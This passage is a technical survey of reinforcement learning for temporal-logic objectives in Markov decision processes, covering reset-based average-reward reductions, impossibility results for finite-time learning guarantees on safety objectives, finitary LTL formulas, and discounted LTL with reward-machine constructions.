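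For other objectives, the product MDP may have dead ends even when the MDP has none. For example, a Büchi automaton for "eventually always $a$, or eventually always not $a$" makes a nondeterministic choice between the two halves and cannot reverse it. Kazemi and colleagues therefore start from a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs and add a reset action, which returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the MDP where it is. Each accepting transition has reward 1, each reset has a negative reward $c$, and everything else has reward 0. The resets make the product communicating, so Differential Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that also estimates the average reward, converges on it.

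The penalty must keep the agent from resetting forever while collecting rewards for accepting transitions. Let $p_{\min}$ be a lower bound on the long-run frequency of resets among the memoryless policies on the product that never stop resetting. If $c < -1/p_{\min}$, all these policies have a negative average, while a policy that never resets has an average of at least 0. An optimal memoryless policy therefore resets only finitely often. If its average is positive, it must earn that average wherever it settles, since otherwise it could move to a better region. It then takes accepting transitions forever and satisfies the objective with probability 1. If the highest average is 0, no policy can satisfy the objective, so every policy is optimal for the objective.

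The learner can simulate this product without knowing $P$ or its support, but the user has to know that the MDP is communicating and has to choose $c$, and $p_{\min}$ depends on $P$. Suppose the objective is "eventually always in the lobby, or infinitely often at the charger". The robot can patrol and recharge every 100 steps, which earns 0.01 per step on average. Or it can stay in the lobby until the crowd pushes it out, which happens with probability 0.001 per step, then reset and go back in. A stay lasts 1,000 steps on average, and all but the first are accepting. With $c = -150$ and two steps outside for the reset and the return, this earns $(999-150)/1002$, or about 0.85 per step, but satisfies the objective with probability 0. The patrol earns more only if $c$ is below about $-989$. As the chance of being pushed out shrinks, this threshold falls without limit, while the support of $P$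 stays the same.

The theorem also covers only memoryless policies on the product. Kazemi and colleagues describe a policy for "eventually always $a$" that sees $a$ once before resetting, then twice, then three times, and so on. If it also visits a state without $a$ around each reset, it violates the objective. But the resets become so rare that its average reward equals that of staying in $a$ forever, whatever the penalty. The translation is therefore not optimality-preserving in the sense of Alur and colleagues, even with the right $c$. A learner that outputs only memoryless policies on the product avoids this problem.

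The experiments compared the average-reward method with two older methods, the sink construction and the use of two discount factors, on ten communicating MDPs with 4 to 2,592 states. In one comparison, no method could return the agent to the initial state. Kazemi and colleagues drew 200 random parameter settings for each method and MDP and trained each for 10 million steps. On many of the MDPs, every setting of the older methods produced a policy with satisfaction probability 0. Some settings of the average-reward method reached probability 1 for each MDP. The older methods were not designed to learn without returning to the initial state, so the result is stronger evidence that resetting the automaton matters than that averages are better than discounts.

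In the other comparison, the older methods could restart from the initial state, and the researchers tuned all parameters by hand. The average-reward method was the fastest on three of the ten MDPs and the slowest on three. On a small frozen-lake grid, it took 0.99 seconds, compared with 20.23 for the sink construction and 9.88 for the method with two discount factors. On a double grid, it took 16.43 seconds, compared with 3.45 and 3.09. In the tuned runs, the default penalty of $c = -1$ was enough on eight MDPs, but one needed $-2$ and another $-150$. During tuning, the researchers used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal.

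## Why small modelling errors rule out finite-time guarantees, 2021–2023

A limit-average reward can equal the satisfaction probability of a safety objective under every policy, but the learner still has to find a good policy for that reward. For discounted rewards, some algorithms find a nearly optimal policy within a number of steps that the user can calculate before learning starts. In 2021, Alur et al. and Yang et al. proved at about the same time that no such algorithm exists for safety objectives. Both proofs rely on the fact that an error in the transition probabilities can be too small to notice and still turn the best policy into the worst one.

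### Robust and fragile objectives

Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a small MDP, adapted from Littman and colleagues. A robot stands on a landing and must never fall down the stairs. It is certain to remain there if it stays and certain to fall if it moves. Staying forever therefore satisfies the objective with probability 1.

If each of these probabilities changes by $\delta$, staying leads to a fall with probability $\delta$ at every step, and moving leads to a permanently safe room with probability $\delta$. A robot that stays forever is then certain to fall eventually, whereas one that moves at once remains safe with probability $\delta$. The best policy is therefore to move at once, however small $\delta$ is, but in the original MDP that policy has satisfaction probability 0, compared with 1 for staying.

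An objective is robust if, for every MDP $\mathcal{M}$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that any policy that is optimal in an MDP within $\delta$ of $\mathcal{M}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in $\mathcal{M}$. Two MDPs are within $\delta$ of each other if they have the same states, actions and labels and their transition probabilities differ by at most $\delta$. Safety is not robust. Limit-average rewards can express safety exactly, so they aren't robust either.

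In the changed MDP, a robot that wrongly stays on the landing loses only $\delta$ in satisfaction probability. The loss is larger in the corridor and gate example from the discussion of GLTL. The gate's satisfaction probability is always 0.7, while the corridor's drops from 1 to 0 as soon as its risk per step is positive. No single policy comes within 0.2 of the best value both with and without this risk.

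Discounted rewards are robust. Kearns and Singh proved this in 2002 in what researchers call the simulation lemma, and a short argument gives a usable bound. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let two MDPs with $n$ states be within $\delta$ of each other. Run the same policy in both and keep the two runs identical for as long as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most $n\delta/2$, so the expected rewards at step $i$ differ by at most $(i+1)n\delta/2$. Adding these up gives

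$$|J_\gamma - J'_\gamma| \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,(i+1)\,\frac{n\delta}{2} \;=\; \frac{n\delta}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the three-state landing example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, no policy's value changes by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 100. A policy that is optimal in one MDP is therefore within 0.03 of optimal in the other.

### Reductions that the learner can simulate

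The impossibility theorem for discounted rewards assumes that the reduction leaves the MDP unchanged. To study reductions that enlarge it, Alur and colleagues first define which enlargements a learner can simulate without knowing $P$. They call these step-wise sampling-based reductions. Each state of the enlarged MDP stores a state of the original one, so $\bar s$ stores $s$ and $\bar s'$ stores $s'$. When the learner takes an action $\bar a$, either the enlarged MDP moves on its own and the stored state stays the same, or the simulator takes one step in the original MDP. The new transition probabilities are

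$$\bar P(\bar s,\bar a,\bar s') \;=\; q_1 \;+\; \sum_{a\in A}\alpha(a)\,q_2(a)\,P(s,a,s').$$

Here $q_1$ is the probability of moving to $\bar s'$ without a step in the original MDP. If there is a step, the learner takes action $a$ with probability $\alpha(a)$. The factor $q_2(a)$ is the probability that a step takes place and the enlarged MDP then moves to $\bar s'$, given that action $a$ leads the original MDP to $s'$. The probabilities $\alpha(a)$, $q_1$ and $q_2(a)$ may depend on $\bar s$ and $\bar a$, and the last two may also depend on $\bar s'$. Neither these probabilities nor the new reward may depend on $P$. The reduction also includes a function $f$ that turns every policy for the enlarged MDP into a policy for the original one.

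The product MDP fits this form with $q_1 = 0$ and with $q_2 = 1$ for the automaton's correct next state. The coin toss that replaces state-dependent discount factors also fits. There, $q_1$ is the probability of ending the run, and $q_2$ is the probability of carrying on. (Strictly, this needs one copy of the final state for each stored state.)

Such a reduction is robust if, for every MDP and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an $\varepsilon' > 0$ such that $f$ turns every policy within $\varepsilon'$ of optimal for the new objective into a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for the old one. A robust reduction also preserves optimality, because an optimal policy is within every $\varepsilon'$ of optimal.

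### Theorem 8: no robust reduction from safety to a robust objective

Theorem 8 of Alur and colleagues rules out any robust step-wise sampling-based reduction from safety to a robust objective that has an optimal policy. The proof uses the landing, with $\mathcal{M}$ as the original MDP and $\mathcal{M}_\delta$ as the changed one, and begins by assuming that such a reduction exists.

The reduction does not use $P$, so it produces the same enlarged states and the same new objective for $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}_\delta$. In the formula for $\bar P$, the original probabilities appear only in a weighted sum whose weights add up to at most 1. The enlarged MDPs $\bar{\mathcal{M}}$ and $\bar{\mathcal{M}}_\delta$ are therefore also within $\delta$ of each other.

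The reduction is robust, so there is an $\varepsilon'$ such that every policy within $\varepsilon'$ of optimal in $\bar{\mathcal{M}}$ gives a policy within 1/2 of optimal in $\mathcal{M}$. The new objective is also robust, so some $\delta$ is small enough that every optimal policy in $\bar{\mathcal{M}}_\delta$ is within $\varepsilon'$ of optimal in $\bar{\mathcal{M}}$. Let $\bar\pi$ be an optimal policy in $\bar{\mathcal{M}}_\delta$. Then $f(\bar\pi)$ keeps the robot safe in $\mathcal{M}$ with probability at least 1/2. But $f(\bar\pi)$ must also be optimal in $\mathcal{M}_\delta$, so it moves at once, which has satisfaction probability 0 in $\mathcal{M}$, a contradiction.

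The theorem is consistent with the limit-average machine for safety, which is a robust reduction, because limit-average rewards are as fragile as safety itself. For discounted rewards, the earlier continuity argument rules out even non-robust reductions if the enlarged MDP is finite. Theorem 8 rules out robust reductions to all other robust objectives, such as the total reward over a fixed number of steps.

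The proof still works if each simulated step takes at most some fixed number of original steps. Without such a limit, it fails at the same point as the earlier continuity argument, because the enlarged MDP's probabilities can jump when a probability in the original MDP reaches 0. Alur and colleagues left open whether a robust reduction to discounted rewards exists in this case. They note that even if one does, it may be hard to use, because a simulated step could take arbitrarily long.

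### No finite-time guarantee for safety

Theorem 8 rules out one way to build a learning algorithm with a guarantee. Theorem 9 rules out every way. It concerns the PAC-MDP guarantee, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses an acceptable error $\varepsilon$ and an acceptable failure probability $\eta$, and the learner outputs a policy after every step. The guarantee is a function $h$ such that, in every MDP and with probability at least $1-\eta$, at most

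$$N = h\big(|S|, |A|, |\varphi|, 1/\eta, 1/\varepsilon\big)$$

of these policies are more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal. The transition probabilities are not among the arguments of $h$. Discounted rewards have algorithms for which $h$ is a polynomial.

In a safety example, a robot starts in a hall and can either stay there or enter a side room for good. In the leaky-room MDP, the hall is safe, but each step in the room causes a violation with probability $\delta$. In the leaky-hall MDP, the room is safe, but each step spent staying in the hall causes a violation with probability $\delta$. In both MDPs, the best policy satisfies the safety objective with probability 1.

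Let $x$ be the probability that a policy keeps the robot in the hall forever, as long as no violation occurs. In the leaky-room MDP, the policy satisfies the objective with probability $x$, because entering the room eventually leads to a violation. In the leaky-hall MDP, the policy can satisfy the objective only by having the robot enter the room, which happens with probability at most $1-x$. The two satisfaction probabilities add up to at most 1, so for $\varepsilon < 1/2$ no policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in both MDPs.

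A learner may be unable to tell the two MDPs apart. With $\delta = 0.0001$, it sees no violation in 1,000 samples with probability at least $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 0.905. For the proof, suppose a learner has a PAC-MDP guarantee with bound $N$ for some $\varepsilon < 1/2$ and $\eta = 0.1$. Let $K = 2N+1$, and choose $\delta$ so small that $(1-\delta)^K \ge 0.9$. In each leaky MDP, the learner sees no violation in its first $K$ samples with probability at least 0.9. It also outputs at most $N$ bad policies with probability at least 0.9, so both happen with probability at least 0.8.

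The same learner can also be run in an MDP where neither place leaks. Any sequence of observations without a violation is at least as likely there as in either leaky MDP. So with probability at least 0.8, at most $N$ of the first $K$ policies are bad for the leaky-room MDP, and the same is true for the leaky-hall MDP. Since $0.8 + 0.8 > 1$, both bounds must hold together in some executions. In those executions, at least $N+1$ policies are good for each leaky MDP. No policy is good for both, so there must be at least $2N+2$ policies, but the learner has output only $2N+1$.

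Alur and colleagues conclude that limit-average rewards have no PAC-MDP algorithm either, because these rewards can express safety objectives. They also conclude that a modified proof covers reachability. The theorem does not rule out algorithms that converge to an optimal policy with no bound on how long convergence takes.

### Which LTL formulas have a guarantee

Theorem 9 shows that the class of safety objectives has no PAC-MDP algorithm. It does not show which individual formulas are to blame. Yang and colleagues answer this for every LTL formula. A formula is finitary if there is a number $H$ such that the first $H$ labels of a sequence always determine whether the sequence satisfies it. Their theorem states that an LTL formula has a PAC-MDP algorithm if and only if it is finitary. (They count the samples needed before the learner outputs a good policy, instead of the number of bad policies,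 but this does not affect the result.)

Finitary formulas form the smallest class in a hierarchy of LTL formulas that Manna and Pnueli published in 1987:

| Class | What its formulas require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | a condition on a fixed number of steps | $a \wedge \mathsf{X}a$ |
| Guarantee | something happens at least once | $\mathsf{F}a$ |
| Safety | something holds at every step | $\mathsf{G}a$ |
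| Obligation | logical combinations of guarantee and safety formulas | $\mathsf{F}a \wedge \mathsf{G}b$ |
| Recurrence | something happens infinitely often | $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}a$ |
| Persistence | something fails only finitely often | $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}a$ |
| Reactivity | logical combinations of recurrence and persistence formulas | $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}a \wedge \mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}b$ |

The finitary formulas are exactly those in both the guarantee class and the safety class. The robot's original task, to reach the charger and never touch the stairs, is an obligation formula, so it has no finite-time guarantee. "Stay off the stairs for the next 100 steps" is finitary and has one. Over 100 steps, a hidden risk of 0.0001 per step changes the satisfaction probability by only about 0.01.

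To prove that non-finitary formulas have no guarantee, Yang and colleagues start with $\mathsf{F}h$ and two MDPs. In the first, action $a_1$ leads from the start to $h$ with probability $p$ and action $a_2$ leads to a dead end $q$ with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second, the two actions swap roles. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two MDPs add up to exactly 1, so no policy is nearly optimal in both. Until the learner sees a transition to $h$ or $q$, the two MDPs produce the same data, and in at least one of them it outputs a good policy with probability at most 1/2. The chance that $N$ samples contain no such transition is at least $(1-p)^N$. The failure probability is therefore at least $\frac12(1-p)^N$, and keeping it to at most $\eta$ requires

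$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log(2\eta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is 16 samples if $p = 0.1$, 161 if $p = 0.01$ and 1,609 if $p = 0.001$. No fixed number of samples is enough for every $p$. The bound holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without having to reach that state first.

Yang and colleagues next extend the bound to all other non-finitary formulas. Each has a sequence of labels that ends in an endlessly repeated block and whose verdict can change after any number of repetitions. For $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{safe}$, the sequence repeats a safe label forever, which satisfies the formula, but an unsafe label after any number of repetitions would violate it. For $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}b$, the sequence repeats $b$ forever, but $b$ could stop appearing after any number of repetitions. To find these sequences, they look in the formula's Rabin automaton for an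 accepting cycle from which a run can still reach a rejecting cycle, or the reverse. They then lengthen the two MDPs and label their states so that the agent reads the repeated block while it waits at the start, and satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches $h$. The lower bound for $\mathsf{F}h$ then applies to the new formula.

For the other direction, a finite automaton can decide a finitary formula within $H$ steps. The learner runs the automaton alongside the MDP and receives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, so the task becomes maximising total reward over $H$ steps. Known algorithms solve this with a number of samples polynomial in the size of the MDP, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$. However, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so meeting the guarantee may still require an impractical number of samples.

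Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, which combine three learning rules with five automaton-based rewards, including those of Sadigh and colleagues, Hahn and colleagues, and Bozkurt and colleagues. A run counted as a success if the learned policy was within 0.1 of optimal. In the two-action MDP, they tested five values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001 and allowed between 10 and 100,000 samples. The success rate rose with the number of samples, but the number needed for a 90% success rate grew as $p$ fell. They describe this growth as exponential. However, each value of $p$ was smaller than the last by a constant factor, so growth in proportion to $1/p$, as in the lower bound, would also look exponential across the five values. A grid world in which moves failed with probability 0.6 to 0.9 gave similar results. The experiments show that existing algorithms have this problem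 in very small MDPs, but the claim about all possible algorithms depends on the proof.

### Continuous objectives

LTL gives every run a value of 0 or 1, but other objectives can take values in between. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proved a theorem that gives GLTL a sample bound independent of $P$, and it applies to every uniformly continuous objective. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have values within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

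An LTL formula satisfies this continuity condition exactly when it is finitary. Its value is always 0 or 1, so two values that differ by at most 1/2 must be equal, and the first $H$ steps therefore decide the formula. Continuity is thus both necessary and sufficient for an LTL formula to be learnable. For objectives in general it is sufficient but not necessary, and Yang and colleagues give an example that is learnable but not continuous.

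They also prove a version for learners that must be computer programs. An objective is computable if a program can read a run step by step and print its value to any chosen accuracy. The program reads only finitely many steps before it prints each approximation, and one can calculate a suitable $H$ from the program. Computable objectives are therefore uniformly continuous, and a program can learn them.

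Their applications include discounted reward machines and the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with both factors fixed. In the latter, everything after step $H$ contributes at most $\gamma^H$ to the value, where $\gamma$ is the larger factor. For an error of 0.01, a horizon of about 46,000 steps is enough when $\gamma = 0.9999$, and about 460,000 when $\gamma = 0.99999$. A user who fixes the factors thus has a learning guarantee for the reward, but the reward agrees with the LTL formula only if $\gamma$ is above a threshold that depends on $P$. The user can raise $\gamma$ to be safe, but the horizon grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

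The general theorem gives little information about practical sample sizes. Its proof treats every possible history of up to $H$ steps as a separate state, and an MDP with two states and two actions has about $10^{12}$ histories of length 20. Yang and colleagues ask only whether any finite bound independent of $P$ exists, so they do not require the number of samples to be polynomial. Discounted reward machines don't need this expansion into histories, because efficient algorithms work directly on the product of the machine and the MDP.

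### Knowledge that restores the guarantee

These theorems seem to conflict with practice, where learners often find good policies for LTL formulas. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that realistic MDPs may have additional structure that makes learning possible. The proofs rely on transitions so rare that the learner never sees them. If the user can rule these out, or limit how long good policies take to succeed, a guarantee becomes possible.

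Knowing only the support of $P$ is not enough. In a modified version of the two MDPs for $\mathsf{F}h$, the better action leads to $h$ with probability $0.9p$ and to $q$ with probability $0.1p$, and the worse action reverses these probabilities. The two MDPs have the same support, but any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two MDPs still add up to 1, and the best value in each is 0.9. The same lower bound on $N$ therefore applies for $\varepsilon < 0.4$.

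It is enough to know a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on all nonzero transition probabilities, because the learner can then determine with high confidence which transitions are possible. If a transition exists, the chance that it does not appear in $m$ samples of its action is at most $(1-p_{\min})^m$. For $p_{\min} = 0.01$, 688 samples bring this chance below 0.001, and for $p_{\min} = 0.0001$, about 69,000 are needed. In 2019, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger used $p_{\min}$ in a reachability algorithm that the user can stop at any time and that returns a policy with a bound on how far it is from optimal. Yang and colleagues point out that this bound can be as large as 1, in which case it gives no information.

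*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) introduced a more direct measure, the recurrence time. Under a fixed memoryless policy, every run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The $\varepsilon$-recurrence time is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run visits every state of one such set twice within $T$ steps. For an MDP, it is the largest such $T$ over all memoryless policies. The first $T$ steps of a run therefore usually show what the run will do forever. In the leaky hall, with $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the recurrence time is about 30,000 steps, because the robot has to stay there long enough for the violation to occur.

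The algorithm of Perez and colleagues takes $T$ as an input. It counts a state-action pair as known after $k$ samples and, until then, pretends that the pair leads to certain success. It repeatedly computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for $T$ steps and updates the model. Under the optimistic assumption, a policy that looks good either is good or soon leads to an unknown pair. The algorithm stops once it knows every pair that it could reach within $T$ steps. With

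$$k = \left\lceil \frac{|S|^2\,T^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\eta} \right\rceil,$$

the final policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\eta$. The total number of steps with a policy more than $9\varepsilon$ below optimal is also polynomial in $|S|$, $|A|$, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\eta$, with probability at least $1-2\eta$.

These numbers are large even for small problems. In one experiment, an agent had to visit two cells of a grid infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and $T$ was 19. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair to guarantee only that the policy is within 0.3 of optimal. The run took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy. In a second experiment, far smaller values of $k$ usually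 worked, and they concluded that their bounds are probably too pessimistic.

A user who knows $p_{\min}$ but not $T$ can use the upper bound

$$T \;\le\; 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\!\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)},$$

but it can be very loose. For the grid, where each move has outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, setting $p_{\min} = 0.2$ gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19.

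For reachability, Svoboda and colleagues used a different quantity in 2024, the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target over runs that reach it. If this is $D$ for some optimal policy, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that policy's successful runs take more than $D/\varepsilon$ steps. The highest probability of reaching the target within $D/\varepsilon$ steps is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the highest probability of reaching it at all, so the learner can solve a fixed-horizon problem instead. For the robot's far route, $D$ is 5 if the door is open with probability 0.2, and 500 steps are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the door is open with probability 0.01, $D$ is 100 and the horizon is 10,000 steps.

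All three quantities depend on $P$, so the user has to get them from somewhere other than the learner's samples, such as the known failure rate of a component. A wrong value may go unnoticed. If the user sets $p_{\min}$ to 0.01 and the hall leaks with probability 0.0001, the learner will probably see no violation in 688 samples and conclude that the hall is safe.

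## Discounted LTL, 2023: what a discounted logic can and cannot offer

GLTL translates exactly into rewards, but its operators expire at random, and its scores for nested formulas can be far from the LTL verdict. When Littman and colleagues introduced GLTL in 2017, they mentioned an alternative, discounted LTL, which discounts the value of a formula directly, but noted that nobody had developed synthesis algorithms for it in probabilistic systems. Alur and colleagues developed some in 2023. They proved that discounted LTL has a finite-time learning guarantee, and showed that a formula whose operators all share one discount factor translates exactly into a discounted reward machine.

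### Values between 0 and 1

A server that answers every request immediately and a server that answers every request after a long wait both satisfy "every request eventually gets a response". Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, added a discounted "until" to the logic so that the faster server gets a higher value. They kept the ordinary operators and studied the worst run of a system without probabilities. The 2023 version discounts every temporal operator, including "next", by a factor $\lambda$ with $0 \le \lambda < 1$. Discounting every operator matters for learning because a logic that kept the ordinary ones would contain LTL and, like LTL, would have no finite-time guarantee.

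Let $w_{i:}$ be the label sequence $w$ from step $i$ onward. The value $V_\varphi(w)$ of a formula is a number between 0 and 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
V_b(w) &= 1 \text{ if } b \in w_0, \text{ otherwise } 0,\\
V_{\neg\varphi}(w) &= 1 - V_\varphi(w),\\
V_{\psi\vee\varphi}(w) &= \max\{V_\psi(w),\, V_\varphi(w)\},\\
V_{\mathsf{X}_\lambda\varphi}(w) &= \lambda\, V_\varphi(w_{1:}),\\
V_{\psi\,\mathsf{U}_\lambda\,\varphi}(w) &= \sup_{i\ge 0}\,\min\Big\{\lambda^i V_\varphi(w_{i:}),\ \min_{0\le j<i}\lambda^j V_\psi(w_{j:})\Big\}.
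\end{aligned}$$

The value of "and" is the smaller of the values of the two formulas it joins. If $b$ first holds at step $n$, then $\mathsf{F}_\lambda b$ has the value $\lambda^n$. If $b$ first fails at step $n$, then $\mathsf{G}_\lambda b$ has the value $1-\lambda^n$. The agent maximises the expected value of the formula over its runs.

For example, suppose a robot first touches a charger at step 3 and the stairs at step 10, and let $\lambda = 0.9$. Then $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,\mathit{charger}$ has value $0.9^3 = 0.729$, $\mathsf{G}_\lambda\neg\mathit{stairs}$ has value $1-0.9^{10} = 0.651$, and their conjunction has the smaller of the two, 0.651. In LTL, the same run violates the formula.

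For a single "always" or "eventually" applied to a proposition, GLTL with expiry probability $1-\lambda$ gives the same values as discounted LTL. The values differ when a formula combines operators. In GLTL the two operators above expire independently, so the conjunction has value $0.729 \times 0.651 = 0.475$. The difference is larger for nested operators. The table adds discounted LTL to the earlier comparison of LTL and GLTL on the patrol objective, where the robot has just left the charger and the gamble succeeds with probability 0.1.

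| Behaviour | LTL | GLTL, expiry 0.01 | Discounted LTL, $\lambda = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharges every ten steps | 1 | about 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Never recharges | 0 | about 0.50 | 0 |
| Gambles | 0.1 | about 0.55 | about 0.10 |

GLTL ranks the gamble first, whereas discounted LTL ranks the three options in the same order as LTL. Discounted LTL also adds no randomness of its own, so it cannot randomly end half of the robot's task early.

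### Why the best policy may need infinite memory

Since values are graded, an agent may have to balance two parts of a formula against each other. In one example from the 2023 paper, the formula is $\mathsf{G}_\lambda p \wedge \mathsf{F}_\lambda\neg p$. No run satisfies both halves in LTL. The agent starts in a state with $p$ and can leave it for good whenever it likes. If it leaves after $k$ steps, the value is

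$$\min\{1-\lambda^k,\ \lambda^k\},$$

which is highest when $\lambda^k$ is close to 1/2. The best $k$ is 7 for $\lambda = 0.9$, 69 for $\lambda = 0.99$ and 693 for $\lambda = 0.999$. A policy that leaves at exactly the right step must count that far, so the memory it needs grows with $\lambda$ but stays finite.

With two discount factors the memory can become infinite. The paper's example works like a queue for a machine. At each step in the queue, the agent gets to the machine with a fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1. It then uses the machine for as long as it chooses and leaves by an exit for good. The formula is

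$$\mathsf{F}_{\lambda_1}\mathsf{G}_{\lambda_2}\,\mathit{machine}\;\wedge\;\mathsf{F}_{\lambda_2}\,\mathit{exit}, \qquad \lambda_1 < \lambda_2 .$$

The first half favours a long session that starts early, and the second favours an early exit. After $k_0$ steps in the queue and $k_1$ steps at the machine, the value is

$$\min\big\{\lambda_1^{k_0}(1-\lambda_2^{k_1}),\ \lambda_2^{k_0+k_1}\big\}.$$

The first term rises with $k_1$ and the second falls, so the best $k_1$ lies where they are about equal, at

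$$\lambda_2^{k_1} \approx \frac{1}{1+(\lambda_2/\lambda_1)^{k_0}} .$$

As $k_0$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks to 0, so the best $k_1$ grows without limit. For $\lambda_1 = 0.8$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.9$, the agent should use the machine for 7 steps after one step in the queue, 13 after 10, and 55 after 50. A policy with finite memory cannot distinguish all possible waiting times, and each has a positive probability, so every such policy achieves less than the best value.

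If the two factors are equal, both terms shrink at the same rate while the agent waits. $k_0$ then drops out of the formula, so the best session length is the same after every queue and the agent doesn't need to remember how long it waited.

The theorem also implies that no finite reward machine can preserve optimality for the queue formula, even if its designer knows the transition probabilities. This is because a finite reward machine always has an optimal policy with finite memory, whether it uses discounted sums or limit averages.

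### Exact synthesis remains open

For LTL, a program that knows the MDP can build a finite product and compute an optimal policy on it. The queue example shows that discounted LTL has no such finite product in general. The 2023 paper therefore leaves open whether any algorithm can compute an optimal policy for a discounted LTL formula in a known MDP. An algorithm can approximate the best value to any desired precision by considering only a long enough prefix of each run, but no approximation can establish that two actions are exactly tied or that the best value equals a given number.

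As of October 2026, the general case still appears to be open. The closest recent result is in *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026), which gives algorithms for maximising the expected utility of a discounted sum in a known MDP, for a broad class of utility functions. This task also requires an agent to take past rewards into account. However, the paper's MDPs have a single discount factor, which must be $1/d$ for an integer $d$, whereas the difficulty in discounted LTL comes from having several.

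### A horizon that does not depend on the environment

An agent that only needs to be nearly optimal can ignore the distant future. In the queue example, no session length gives a value above 0.00002 after 50 steps of queueing, so an agent that stops counting at that point loses almost nothing.

If two label sequences agree on their first $n$ labels, their values under any discounted formula differ by at most $\lambda_{\max}^n$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the formula's largest discount factor. When an operator looks $i$ steps ahead, the sequences still agree on $n-i$ labels from there, so the inner values differ by at most $\lambda_{\max}^{n-i}$. The operator multiplies this difference by at most $\lambda_{\max}^i$, which gives at most $\lambda_{\max}^n$ again. The bound therefore holds however deeply the operators are nested, and "not", "and" and "or" do not increase the difference.

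Alur and colleagues turn this into a learning algorithm:

1. Choose a horizon $T \ge \log\varepsilon/\log\lambda_{\max}$, so that later labels change the value by at most $\varepsilon$. For $\lambda_{\max} = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 459 steps.
2. Build an MDP whose states store the original state and all labels so far, and which stops after $T$ steps.
3. Pay a single reward at the end, equal to the value of the formula on the labels seen, and run a known algorithm for fixed horizons.

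The paper gives a PAC-MDP guarantee that the resulting policy is within $2\varepsilon$ of optimal. Yang and colleagues' theorem on computable objectives leads to the same conclusion. For LTL, the factor is 1, so the bound $\lambda_{\max}^n$ is 1 for every $n$ and gives no horizon. For example, a first charge at step one million still changes the value of $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charger}$ from 0 to 1.

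If staying in the leaky hall carries a risk of 0.0001 per step, a robot that stays there forever satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{safe}$ with probability 0. But under $\mathsf{G}_\lambda\,\mathit{safe}$ with $\lambda = 0.99$ it scores 0.990, so a learner that overlooks the leak loses at most 0.01.

This algorithm is impractical because, like the proof of that theorem, it treats whole histories as states. Even with a single proposition, there are about $10^{138}$ label histories of length 459. The guarantee also depends on the discount factors $\lambda$. A PAC-MDP bound may depend on the size of the formula, which here has to include the digits needed to write each $\lambda$. Otherwise, formulas of the same size could have $\lambda$ arbitrarily close to 1, and no single bound would cover them all.

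### From a formula to a reward machine

Theorem 3 of the 2023 paper states that if all operators in a formula share one discount factor $\lambda$, the formula has a finite reward machine whose discounted sum of rewards, with the same $\lambda$, equals the formula's value on every label sequence. The learner therefore does not need to store whole histories. The machine reads the label of the current state, starting with the initial state. Every reward lies between 0 and $1-\lambda$, and a reward of $1-\lambda$ at every step gives a discounted sum of 1.

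The construction builds a machine for each subformula, starting with the innermost. For a proposition $b$, the machine reads the first label, then outputs a reward of $1-\lambda$ forever if the label contains $b$ and 0 forever otherwise. For "not", the construction replaces each reward $c$ with $1-\lambda-c$. For $\mathsf{X}_\lambda\varphi$, the machine outputs 0 for one step and then starts the machine for $\varphi$.

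"Or" is harder, because the larger of two sums may not be known until late in the run. The combined machine runs both component machines and keeps track of the difference between their totals. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the discounted totals after $n$ steps, it stores

$$\zeta = \frac{R_1-R_2}{\lambda^n}.$$

At each step, the combined machine gives the reward that brings its own total up to the larger of the two components' totals. A component's future rewards add up to at most $\lambda^n$, so once $\zeta$ is at least 1, the second component can no longer overtake the first, and the combined machine drops it. Likewise, the machine drops the first component once $\zeta$ is at most $-1$.

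The paper works this out for $p \vee \mathsf{X}_\lambda q$ with $\lambda = 2/3$. Suppose the first label contains neither proposition and the second contains $q$:

| Step | Reward from $p$ | Reward from $\mathsf{X}_\lambda q$ | Combined reward | $\zeta$ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $-1/2$ |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $-5/4$ |
| later | dropped | 1/3 | 1/3 | none |

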